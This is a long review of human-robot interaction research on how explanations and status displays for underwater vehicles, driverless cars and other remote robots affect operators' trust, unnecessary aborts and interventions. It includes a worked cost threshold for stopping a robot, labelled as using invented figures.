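# Explaining Robot Plans and Failures to Remote Operators: Effects on Trust, Interruptions and Deployment

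## What does a remote operator supervise, and what can a robot explain?

A remote operator supervises, advises or controls a robot that they cannot observe directly. These robots include underwater survey vehicles, inspection robots in the energy industry and driverless taxis. The operator sees only what the robot transmits, which may be a symbol on a map and a few numbers. Researchers in human-robot interaction have therefore built software that reports what a robot has detected, what it will do next and why something went wrong. The practical question is whether these reports help an operator decide when to leave the robot alone and when to step in.

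An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed submarine that carries out a survey on its own once an operator has uploaded a mission plan. On the way to its survey area, an AUV might start to spiral upwards even though the planning software did not predict a climb. The operator has a map of the predicted track, a table of status values, and an intermittent link to the vehicle.

When an underwater vehicle unexpectedly rises towards the surface, the reason may be routine. Satellite positioning signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so its software estimates its position from the vehicle's motion, and the error grows. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software can interrupt a transit, surface the vehicle to get a new position, known as a GPS fix, and then resume the transit. But the vehicle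 may also be moving to the shallow depth that its plan treats as safe for travel, and some vehicles surface when a health check fails. These cases look much the same on the map. Gavriilidis and colleagues note that an experienced operator could think of several reasons for such a change, while a novice might not be able to guess at any.

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) presents a chat interface for this kind of situation. In its example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, and the software lists two possible reasons, a GPS fix and a move to the safe depth of five metres. It gives each medium confidence (a probability between 40 and 80 per cent). When the operator asks again later, the software has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence (above 80 per cent). Until then, the operator has to decide whether to act or wait without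 knowing which reason is correct.

Real faults at sea are often just as hard to interpret. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (Celi, Zacchini and Ferri, 2026) draws on experience at NATO's maritime research centre. In its example, a payload program restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed occasionally loses its lock. An operator could tolerate any one of these problems, but together they undermine confidence in the navigation. Someone has to work out what changed first and what followed from it, then continue, change or end the mission. In the authors' experience, this diagnosis delays many sea trials more than the lack of a planner or controller does. This is a believable judgement from practitioners, but they give no timings to support it.

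### Monitoring, remote assistance and direct remote control

The operator's options for dealing with the spiral depend on the job. In monitoring, the vehicle makes the decisions and the operator watches. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine for AUVs. The operator enters objectives, such as an area to survey or a suspected mine to revisit, and the software calculates a provisional track for each vehicle. The operator accepts the tracks or moves objectives between vehicles, then releases them. After that, a vehicle may leave its track whenever circumstances change, such as when a current shifts or a sensor detects a new object, so a departure does not necessarily mean something is wrong. The operator's main decision is whether to interrupt.

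In remote assistance, a remote person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. Driverless taxis are the familiar example. The assistant needs to see the specific choice the vehicle faces, and settles it without steering. *NemeSys* (2025) proposes something close to this under water, where a remote operator sends short mission updates over a low-bandwidth link to a vehicle that would otherwise follow a script. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a design for ship-hull inspection, goes further by letting operators inspect, modify or override the behaviour tree, a branching chart of conditions and actions that governs the mission. Overriding a branch is more than advice, and in practice the line between assisting and controlling is blurred.

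In direct remote control, the operator steers the robot. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) describes how the pilot of a remotely operated underwater vehicle judges the clearance around it from a partial, flat camera image and sees the result of each command only after a delay. The plan is mostly the pilot's own, so an explanation of it would be of little use, but a better view of the surroundings would help a great deal.

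One person may do all three jobs in a shift. Engineers call this shared autonomy when decision authority moves between the vehicle and the operator, and *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions* (2025) gives reasons for involving both. Conventional remote piloting often leaves the operator overloaded and with a poor understanding of the situation, while underwater communication is too unpredictable for the vehicle to rely on commands. An operator could not steer the spiralling AUV over a link that keeps dropping out, so its software has to make some decisions during the gaps, when the operator cannot ask about them.

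### Trust, reliance and understanding

Trust is an operator's willingness to rely on a robot when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. An operator who sees the spiral and is content to let it run trusts the vehicle, at least in this respect. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its situation too unforeseen, for anyone to understand it completely. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach their goals. Other writers define it as an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues compare the two uses in a conference paper and connect them with the example of a driver who thinks a navigation system will probably get them there on time and is therefore willing to follow its route. Both uses assume some doubt, because an operator who knew for certain that the AUV would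 come back with its data would not need to trust it.

Trustworthiness is how far the robot does in fact behave as it should: whether this AUV, having taken its fix, does go back and finish the survey. People's trust can drift away from it quite easily. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), participants shared a mission with a red robot and a blue one that were identical or nearly so. They perceived the two differently all the same, often on the strength of speed, and some picked a favourite. (Some engineers put more into the word. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* counts transparency and the possibility of human intervention as parts of trustworthiness, which makes it harder to ask whether a more transparent robot also behaves better.)

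Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the AUV alone or sending the abort command, and it may not match how much the operator trusts the vehicle. An operator who distrusts the AUV may still wait because an abort would waste a day of ship time. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, therefore recommend that experimenters combine a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour.

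Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the robot's actual ability in the situation at hand. An operator shows overtrust if, after watching forty routine fixes, they approve without question a climb caused by a leak, and undertrust if they abort the mission at an ordinary fix. Sanneman and Shah object to the common practice of giving "increased trust" as the purpose of robot explanations. They argue that explanations should bring trust into line with what the robot can do, since an explanation that persuades people to rely on a poor robot does harm.

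A single overall level of trust won't achieve that, because a robot can be more reliable in some settings or functions than in others. Sanneman and Shah imagine a semi-autonomous car trained on plenty of highway data and little city data, which deserves more trust on highways than in cities. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots in rough terrain, applies the same point to functions, since an operator might trust a robot's terrain mapping but distrust its path planning. The AUV's operator could likewise trust its depth control but doubt its position estimate. Still, nobody can test a robot in every setting beforehand, so for unfamiliar settings Sanneman and Shah suggest starting with an overall figure, such as miles between failures.

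A mental model is the operator's understanding of what the robot can do, what it is doing and why. It can be functional (the vehicle comes up for a fix before a survey) or structural (position error builds up under water, and a software rule triggers the fix). Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Robb and colleagues quote the engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition, which has three parts: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen soon. For the spiral, that means noticing that the depth reading is falling, recognising a position fix, and expecting the transit to resume. Endsley also devised a way to measure it by freezing the task without warning and asking the operator about the situation. Robb and colleagues used a similar method and counted accurate answers.

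Transparency is how much an interface shows of the robot's state, reasoning and expected results, whether or not anyone asks. For example, a status line that always displays the AUV's current behaviour and next objective adds transparency. An explanation answers a question about why the robot did, will do or could not do something. "The vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix" explains the spiral. An explanation can also address why something has not happened. In another example from Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, the operator asks why the vehicle has gone a long time without a fix, and the software replies that the mission rules forbid fixes on that leg. A faithful explanation gives the reasons that actually produced the behaviour, but a remote operator has few ways to tell it from one that is merely plausible.

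### World model, plan and cause of failure

Robb and colleagues argue that robots need to communicate their view of the world, their actions and their reasoning for operators to trust them and avoid costly, unnecessary aborts. For an operator, it is useful to divide this content slightly differently, by the question each message answers.

A robot's world model is its internal representation of its surroundings, its own state and its uncertainty about both. A message from it might read, "Depth 12 metres and decreasing; position uncertain by about 80 metres; no obstacle detected." From this, the operator can learn what the robot has registered and how sure its estimates are. The operator still cannot tell whether the vehicle is in trouble, since a vehicle in trouble could send the same figures. The large uncertainty is a clue, though, because it is a good reason to get a position fix.

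A message about the plan or intention might read, "The vehicle will surface for a GPS fix and then resume its transit to the survey area." The operator then knows what should happen next and can check whether it does. If the vehicle surfaces, gets a position and stays there, the operator can tell that something is wrong sooner than they could from the map alone.

A message about the cause of a failure tells the operator what to repair or avoid before the next launch. It might read, "The vehicle abandoned the survey because its speed sonar lost contact with the seabed." Operators need this information separately from messages about the robot's world model and its plan. A robot can have an accurate world model and a poor plan, or follow a sensible plan based on a false picture of the seabed, and software that describes plans well may be unable to diagnose a broken sensor. A message about the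 plan may even falsely reassure an operator who is wondering about a fault, because the vehicle may intend to resume its transit but be unable to.

### What distance takes away

A remote operator relies on telemetry, the data a robot sends about itself, whereas an engineer standing next to the robot can hear a motor strain and see a part it dropped. Under water, telemetry travels mostly as sound. Robb and colleagues point out that acoustic links carry far less data than radio does above the surface, and often cannot deliver everything an operator needs for an informed decision. The data also arrive late, so the status table shows the vehicle as it was some time ago.

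The shortage of data also limits explanations. Gavriilidis and colleagues planned to run their explanation software ashore, using whatever data the vehicles sent during the mission, so it could explain only what the link had delivered. Celi and colleagues suggest using one language model in the command centre to sort incoming data and logs, and another on board to help pick out the information most worth transmitting. Neither model would have access to the controls.

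An operator may supervise several AUVs at once, each with its own objectives, and any of them may be off its predicted track for good or bad reasons. The operator's attention is limited, so it matters which messages interrupt and which wait until the operator asks. The interface that Robb and colleagues built warns about vehicle faults and low batteries unprompted and keeps critical alerts on the screen, while the operator can ask for the rest. More explanation isn't always better. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) draws on earlier research which found that people take the time to process an explanation only if they expect the benefit to be worth the effort.

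Gavriilidis and colleagues connect these conditions to operators' behaviour. They say that operators trust a vehicle less when it does something unexpected, and that low trust can lead to unnecessary interruptions. The reasoning is sensible, but they offer it as the motivation for their software and did not measure these effects.

### Do people trust remote robots less?

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues claim in *Explain Yourself*, and repeat in *Explainable Autonomy*, that remote robots typically inspire less trust than robots in the same room. If distance itself lowers trust, remote operators start with less of it, and explanations might make up the difference.

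The oldest study they cite is *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2008). Participants did simple book-moving tasks with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a video display, and separate tasks tested greetings, cooperation, trust and personal space. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both conditions. To test trust, the robot gave an unusual instruction, which people were more likely to follow when the robot was physically present. They also gave it more personal space when it was in the room. Adding three-dimensional information to clear up ambiguities in the video did not change this pattern.

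This is decent evidence that presence affects compliance, but it provides very little evidence about AUV operators. Participants chose whether to obey a robot's instruction, whereas an operator supervises a robot and chooses whether to let it carry on. People may also do an odd thing for a humanoid standing in front of them out of politeness or social pressure, and a participant who hesitated over a strange request on a screen was not necessarily the one with badly calibrated trust.

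The other evidence is broader but has the same limits. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they shared the user's space than when they appeared on a screen, and that users performed better. The survey assessed the direction of the effects without pooling their sizes, and its conclusions concern social robots. *Explain Yourself* also cites an earlier study by its own research group, but that study compared two interfaces to an underwater vehicle and had no condition with a robot in the room.

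Later experiments are consistent with this but don't settle it. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), ratings of trust and reliance were higher in the experiment with a physical robot than in the one without, but the researchers ran no statistical test on the difference. How long the robot made people wait strongly influenced both trust and reliance. Distance usually adds waiting time, so a simple comparison of nearby and remote robots would not separate the effects of distance and waiting.

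Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, planned a test that comes closer to supervision. A robot cuts a banana with a sharp knife and dispenses medicine, succeeding in about 80 per cent of trials. Participants watch nine trials, either live or as recordings, and press a red stop button if they feel unsafe or expect a failure. The researchers predicted that people would trust the physically present robot less, because they would be in the room with a real knife. The team's later slides, *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, report that people perceived the physically present robot more favourably. The slides do not report whether those people also pressed the button less, which an AUV operator's employer would want to know.

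There is fair evidence that people warm to a robot in the same room, but almost none that professional operators distrust a working vehicle because it is far away. Losing contact with the robot is a more concrete reason for distrust. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, some participants were ready to trust their robots again once communications returned and the robots answered their calls. One would return only to "half trust", having learned that the robot could cut out for a long time without warning.

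## When is it a mistake to stop the robot, and why do operators do it?

Stopping a robot sets back its work even when nothing is wrong with it. An underwater vehicle that surfaces early brings back only part of its survey, and the ship may have to stay another day to get the rest. But leaving a faulty vehicle alone can mean losing it. An operator who sees the vehicle climb and doesn't know why can't be sure which mistake they are about to make, but they can compare how much they would lose from each.

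### The stopping threshold

Suppose that stopping costs an amount C_A and averts a loss C_F, which would otherwise occur with probability p. Letting the robot continue then has an expected cost of p × C_F, while stopping costs C_A whether or not there was a fault. The operator should stop only when p × C_F is greater than C_A, which means

p > C_A / C_F

In an example with invented figures, an abort costs £20,000 in ship time and losing the vehicle costs £1 million, so stopping is worthwhile when the chance of loss exceeds 2 per cent. The vehicle starts to climb, and the operator estimates from experience that 5 per cent of such climbs come from a fault that would destroy it. Continuing has an expected cost of £50,000, which is more than the cost of an abort, so the operator should stop.

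Suppose the vehicle sends the message "taking a position fix", which appears in 95 per cent of harmless climbs. How much this should reassure the operator depends on how often the same message appears during a fault. Out of 10,000 climbs, 9,500 are harmless, and 9,025 of those come with the message. If the message also appears in 10 per cent of the 500 faults, or 50 climbs, the chance of a fault given the message is 50 in 9,075, or about 0.55 per cent, and the operator should let the vehicle continue. If it appears in 60 per cent of faults, the chance is 300 in 9,325, or about 3.2 per cent, and the operator should still stop the vehicle. The two choices break even when the message appears in about 37 per cent of faults.

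The operator reads the same message in both cases, but in the 10 per cent case it cuts the average cost of a climb from £20,000 to £6,850. In the 60 per cent case it has no value for this decision, because the operator should stop with or without it. Faults are rare, so operators get few chances to learn what the vehicle sends during a fault.

Operators can also learn from a missing message. If the message appears in 95 per cent of harmless climbs and only 10 per cent of faults, a climb without it has a 49 per cent chance of being a fault.

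The rule assumes that stopping always saves the vehicle. If stopping works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent, and an operator facing a 3.2 per cent chance of a fault should continue after all. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting a minute for more data, which may be better than stopping or continuing if the delay does little harm.

Owners of underwater vehicles already do something similar when they plan a campaign. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) describe a procedure that calculates an acceptable risk of loss from the vehicle's purchase and running costs, its depreciation and the owner's appetite for risk. The probability of a loss is harder to estimate. For *Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis* (2009), Griffiths, Brito and colleagues asked four specialists how likely each of 37 kinds of fault or incident was to end in the loss of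 a small survey vehicle. Their estimates often differed by a factor of a hundred or more. With a threshold of 2 per cent, one specialist could reasonably abort a mission that another would continue.

The same paper gives fault and accident rates for three types of military drone, which work out to 33 to 161 faults per serious accident. The risk per fault is therefore roughly 0.6 to 3 per cent, a range that spans the invented threshold. Crews were presumably dealing with those faults, so ignoring one would have been riskier.

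### Why more trust is not better calibration

An operator who correctly stops at a 5 per cent chance of a fault will find that the vehicle was fine 19 times out of 20. Those 19 stops are unnecessary aborts, because the vehicle would have finished acceptably if left alone, but they were not bad decisions. Stopping is a mistake when the chance of a fault, judged on what the operator could have known, is below the threshold. Assessing how well operators decide therefore requires counting the faults they caught and missed as well as the unnecessary aborts.

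| | Operator lets the robot continue | Operator stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot would have completed the mission acceptably** | Correct reliance | Unnecessary abort |
| **Robot would have failed** | Missed fault | Justified stop |

An average trust score combines the two rows. To see why this matters, suppose that 95 of 100 unexplained climbs are harmless and faults cause the other five, with the same costs as before. The operators' behaviour with each display is again invented.

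| What the operator sees | Harmless climbs left alone (of 95) | Faults missed (of 5) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 50 | 1 | £1.98 million |
| Map and a message that reassures in nearly every case | 85 | 4 | £4.22 million |
| Map and a message that seldom appears during a fault | 85 | 1 | £1.28 million |

Both messages raise reliance by a similar amount. Operators leave the vehicle alone 51 times with only the map, 89 times with one message and 86 times with the other. A researcher who measured only reliance would probably call both messages a success, although one of them more than doubles the cost.

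### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires are the most common method of measuring trust. Participants rate statements such as "The robot is dependable" on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, either once or repeatedly during a task. The ratings are easy to collect, but a score of five out of seven doesn't correspond to a particular probability of a fault, so researchers can't compare it with a stopping threshold. Bets on whether the robot will succeed allow a closer comparison, because the stake a person accepts implies a probability.

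Other researchers measure behavior by counting interventions, but people step in for many reasons. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites recordings of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were optional adjustments, such as changing speed in a curve. Those drivers wanted a different ride but did not necessarily doubt the car.

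Trust ratings may also not match how often people intervene. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti (2025) gave 36 passengers in a virtual-reality car a button for intervening, and defined an intervention as unnecessary if it departed from the car's planned behaviour when that behaviour would have been safe and efficient. Passengers who reported more trust pressed the button slightly less, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Spoken and written explanations did not differ significantly in their effect on trust or interventions. The lack of a clear correlation between trust and interventions supports Sanneman and Shah's advice to collect both kinds of measure, though a study of 36 people could easily have missed a modest relationship.

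A third approach is to measure how long people leave the robot unattended. Engineers originally used the term neglect tolerance for how well a robot keeps working when nobody attends to it, but trust researchers now also use it for a person's willingness to look away. Comparing the two would measure calibration directly. If a robot can safely run alone for ten minutes and its operator checks it every 20 seconds, the operator is wasting attention.

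### What makes operators step in?

*MILE* (2025) presents a method for training robots from human corrections, which includes a model of when people intervene. In this model, the decision depends on what the person expects the robot to do next, how bad the result could be, and how much effort it takes to step in. This is close to the stopping rule, with the probability taken from the operator's mental model. So an operator can weigh the possible harm and the effort correctly and still intervene needlessly, because they are wrong about what the robot will do next.

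McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tested this with simulated vehicles crossing a screen full of obstacles. Each vehicle had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an obstacle and steering around it. The supervisor had to remove any obstacle that a vehicle had missed, judging only by how the vehicle moved. The supervisor lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, so removing one was worthwhile only if the chance of a crash was above about 50 per cent. The chance that a vehicle heading for an obstacle had missed it was only 20 per cent, so the supervisor needed some further sign of trouble before acting.

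When vehicles turned at the last safe moment, supervisors had little information to judge by and made an average of 12.54 unnecessary interventions per trial. The researchers had earlier asked each of the 12 participants to show where they would step in, and used this to estimate the distance from obstacles that each one considered safe. When the vehicles kept to that personal margin, they turned when people expected them to, and unnecessary interventions fell to 7.31 without any verbal explanation. Interventions fell to 4.68 when the vehicles stayed far from every obstacle, but this was not significantly different from the result with the personal margin. Trust ratings did not rise significantly with the personal margin, even though people intervened much less.

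Operators seem especially likely to intervene when a robot stops moving. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots during training and tended to take over when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how experience affects this impatience. Twenty-seven people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to, and everyone watched the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each intervention and compared the area the robot covered with the area it would have covered alone, which can't be observed in a real mission once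 someone has intervened.

The 11 novices intervened earlier than the others, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. Their interventions produced no significant gain over leaving the robot alone. The 11 intermediate and five experienced participants waited longer and did better. In one tunnel, where the robot kept moving almost to the end of the mission, it covered more ground alone than with human help. After another tunnel, one experienced participant admitted that the robot would probably have recovered on its own if they had been more patient. Despite their results, novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while intermediate participants averaged 4.2.

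These results need some caution because the study had only five experienced operators, and people who are told they may intervene once are likely to look for an occasion. The statistical analysis also treats each person's four missions as if four separate people had supervised them, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who has often seen a robot free itself from a wall has a better estimate of p than someone who hasn't. Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather the robot asked for help than have to work out for themselves when it needed it.

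Intervening can also help a mission, for example when an operator gets a robot past an obstacle that is holding it up. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, sent teams of three or four real robots to search an outdoor course for hidden objects. Two expert operators each supervised three missions in which they could intervene and watched three in which they could not. The teams with an active operator found 94 per cent of the objects and had two safety-related stops, while the robots alone found 84 per cent and had three. Much of the difference in objects found came from one pair of runs, in which the robots alone were held up at a narrow gap and found seven objects, compared with 14 for the team with an active operator.

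After the missions without intervention, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less in future, though they also said the robots' behaviour was not always clear. Watching the robots succeed seems to have changed the operators' minds without much explanation, but this is only what two people who already knew the system very well said they intended to do.

### When an expected alert goes missing

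*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) is the closest test of whether a status display reduces unnecessary interventions. Twenty-four participants acted as remote operators for driverless cars. On one large screen, they watched videos from fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles, for 15 minutes each. They did no driving. If they thought a vehicle was stuck, they handed it over to an imaginary colleague. The trials were part of Bogg and Birrell's larger study of how many vehicles one person can monitor, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025).

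The vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. Many stops were routine, such as a wait at traffic lights or a passenger getting in. The researchers expected participants to call for help in others, such as when a vehicle requested assistance or stayed still after the lights turned green. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average. The display showed a timer, a short text message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border around each video. The border turned amber once a vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds, but in every trial the researchers withheld this alert during one vehicle's final stop. Half of these final stops needed help.

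With the alert, participants made fewer unnecessary interventions (p = .002) but also missed more vehicles that needed help (p = .004). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more stuck vehicles without it. The alert apparently made participants more willing to leave any stationary vehicle alone, but no better at telling which ones were stuck. The paper calls the alert a "double-edged sword", though its subtitle mentions only the reduction in unnecessary interventions.

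The instructions help explain why a warning colour had a calming effect. The researchers introduced amber to draw attention to vehicles that might be getting stuck, but they told participants that an amber vehicle had stopped and had estimated that the stop was probably temporary.

The experiment has a serious confound. The amber border appeared in about 68 per cent of stops, so participants had learned to expect it during a long one. When it didn't appear, they could reasonably suspect that something was wrong with the vehicle, just as the AUV's operator should worry when the usual message about a position fix doesn't arrive. The experiment therefore compares an expected alert with a missing one, and can't show how operators would behave if they had never had the alert. Testing that would take a separate group using a display without it. The altered stop also always came last for its vehicle,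 so tiredness or practice may have affected the results.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.828). Some of this correlation is inevitable, since a longer stop leaves more time to press the button. Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs, which averaged 45 seconds, accounted for 53.7 per cent of all unnecessary interventions, followed by traffic lights (22.4 per cent), congestion (17.4 per cent) and pedestrians on the road (6.4 per cent).

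Bogg and Birrell attribute the rest to the Zeigarnik effect, in which unfinished tasks stay on people's minds, and to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. They measured neither. One participant gave a simpler explanation. As time passed with no further information, this person began to suspect that the stop was a malfunction rather than deliberate. That suspicion is reasonable when most stops end within 20 seconds, and a message such as "passenger still boarding" might have prevented it. Several participants asked for such updates.

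The vehicle's text messages had the strongest influence on participants. When a vehicle asked for help, participants provided it 92 per cent of the time, and when it didn't ask, they left it alone 94 per cent of the time. These figures measure how often participants agreed with the vehicle, not how often they were right. Some vehicles needed help but didn't ask for it, including some that stopped without giving a reason, and participants who left them alone missed a fault.

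Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirmation when it is performing as expected and send nothing when it is unsure. Silence would then be a useful signal on a good city network, but much less useful under water, where the operator couldn't tell whether the vehicle was unsure or its message had been lost.

### An explanation given in advance

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) tested whether an explanation makes people more willing to look away from a robot. Sixty participants played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever it entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half heard beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each participant saw three runs of about a minute, each on a different map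 and, they believed, with a different robot. In two of the three runs, the robot entered a square that required a button press.

The researchers used performance in the game as a measure of neglect tolerance, reasoning that someone watching the robot would press fewer keys and lose more often. On the first two maps, participants who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost less often than the others. By the third map the difference had disappeared, presumably because everyone had learned how the robot behaved. All participants reported the robot's errors quickly and accurately, so the extra attention to the game did not make them worse at monitoring the robot.

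The evidence for this is weak. The explanation had no significant effect overall. Its effect varied significantly between maps (p = .045 for key presses and p = .014 for losses), but the differences on individual maps were not significant. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so some feature of the third map, rather than growing familiarity, could have removed the difference.

The questionnaires showed no overall effect of the explanation on trust. They did detect the effect of errors, as participants rated the robot as less dependable, less reliable and less worthy of trust after it made one. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that surveys fail to detect subtle changes that behaviour reveals. That may well be right, but with a result this marginal, there may also have been little for the surveys to detect. The explanation did affect judgements of malfunction. Ratings were highest when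 a robot entered a forbidden square after participants had heard that it was programmed to avoid that square, because they could compare what it did with what it was supposed to do.

It is also unclear whether the early effect improved calibration. The explanation encouraged people to pay less attention to a robot that later made an error in two out of three runs. They missed little, because the task was easy and the robot was within arm's reach. Participants had no way to stop the robot, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about aborts.

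### Aborted missions at sea

Griffiths and colleagues analysed 189 missions by two REMUS-100 underwater vehicles that a Californian university used for coastal research. The logs contain 507 faults and incidents, so an operator who aborted at every fault report would have finished few surveys. The university judged 173 missions (91.5 per cent) successful and lost neither vehicle. Seven recurring problems made up 92 per cent of the faults and incidents, and several were minor, such as a vehicle failing to dive at the first attempt.

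Twenty-eight of these missions had aborts that the operators did not initiate. Operators initiated another 31 aborts themselves, for reasons such as nearby sailboats or a wish to finish early. Those reasons have little to do with distrust, and a better explanation of the vehicle's behaviour would not have removed the hazard from the sailboats.

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, provide newer figures from 445 deployments of Sentry, a deep-sea research vehicle. They used two language models to classify the operators' written dive reports and settled disagreements by hand. Of these deployments, 253 had no issues, 168 departed from the plan but still met their main goals, and 24 (5.4 per cent) ended in a mid-dive abort. So seven in eight of the 192 deployments that did not go to plan still met their main goals. In some of those, though, the operators intervened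 and fixed the problem, so we cannot conclude that they could have ignored it.

Neither set of records shows how many aborts were unnecessary, because nobody knows what the vehicle would have done if left alone. The records also don't compare missions with and without explanations. Gavriilidis and colleagues claim that unexplained behaviour leads to unnecessary interruptions, but this remains untested in the field. There is also no direct evidence here that explanations reduce aborts of real missions. The nearest evidence comes from simulations, videos and a toy robot on a table.

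The gap exists partly because aborts are rare. At Sentry's abort rate, a conventional trial would need roughly 830 dives with explanations and 830 without to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of aborts, and Sentry's dives typically last 12 to 24 hours. Celi and colleagues propose measures that would be easier to collect at sea, including the time operators take to diagnose a problem, their workload and the quality of the support they receive. Researchers could record a diagnosis time for every incident, rather than only for aborts. A faster diagnosis can still be wrong, so they would also need to check each diagnosis against the vehicle's logs after recovery.

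## How can a robot convey what it perceives and how sure it is?

An operator deciding whether to stop a robot has to estimate how likely it is to fail. Much of the evidence is in the robot's world model, which usually contains a map, detected objects, the robot's position and the state of its hardware, with probabilities attached to some of them. Designers have to choose which parts to show and how to show uncertainty.

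### Putting a world model on a screen

If the link can carry video, software can draw a labelled box around each object the robot has detected. The operator can compare the boxes with the picture and notice a pedestrian who has no box. A map of detections doesn't allow this check, because an empty area may be clear or unexplored. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, addressed this ambiguity by leaving the unexplored parts of their map dark.

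Overlays can also hide parts of the video. The interface in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) puts vehicle data over the bonnet and along the top edge of the video, where it covers little of the road. Another option is a bird's-eye view, which combines data from several sensors into a picture from above. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) tested this view with 18 people, mostly students with little remote-driving experience, who drove full-size vehicles. One task was to stop exactly at a marked line, which depends on knowing where the front of the vehicle is.

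Showing an uncertain position as a single dot is misleading. An AUV that may be 80 metres from its estimated position could instead appear as a circle with an 80-metre radius, which shrinks after each position fix. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, describe an air traffic experiment that similarly used colours and symbols to show how far an aircraft's speed and heading might vary. This helped people more than a single probability did, even when the probability came with an explanation of the reasoning.

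Chen and colleagues also give examples of displays for plans and hardware. A proposed route can appear as a dashed line that becomes solid once the operator approves it. A grid of blocks can represent fuel, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel, so the operator can see in advance whether a plan would use too much. But one icon combined five kinds of evidence about risk, and Chen and colleagues warn that operators would struggle to remember all the combinations.

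Probabilities are especially awkward to display. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, although it changes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. With the earlier 2 per cent threshold, an AUV's operator should stop the vehicle at a 95 per cent chance of survival and leave it alone at 99 per cent. Verbal labels can hide this difference. In the chat interface by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, "high confidence" covers everything above 80 per cent, so an operator could have good reason to abort even when a harmless explanation is labelled "high confidence".

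Researchers disagree about the best format for showing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues favour ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, but admit that the literature is far from clear. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews studies of automated cars with mixed results. A simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised trust and situation awareness in one study, while abstract bars lowered trust and led drivers to take control sooner in another. Either result could be an improvement, depending on how reliable the car was.

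### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues sort the information an interface can offer into three levels, in a scheme called the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It borrows from Endsley's three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting), but it describes what the interface should provide, not what the operator knows. For the spiralling AUV, the levels might look like this:

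- **Level 1, current state, goals and proposed actions:** "Depth 12 metres. Surfacing for a position fix."
- **Level 2, reasoning and constraints:** "Position uncertainty has passed the 80-metre limit for this survey."
- **Level 3, projected outcomes and their uncertainty:** "Expected at the surface in two minutes. 97 per cent chance of resuming the transit."

An operator doesn't always need all three. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough. Like Sanneman and Shah, Chen and colleagues want trust to match the robot's ability, so they don't expect more transparency to always raise trust. A later version, in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, adds information that the person gives the machine.

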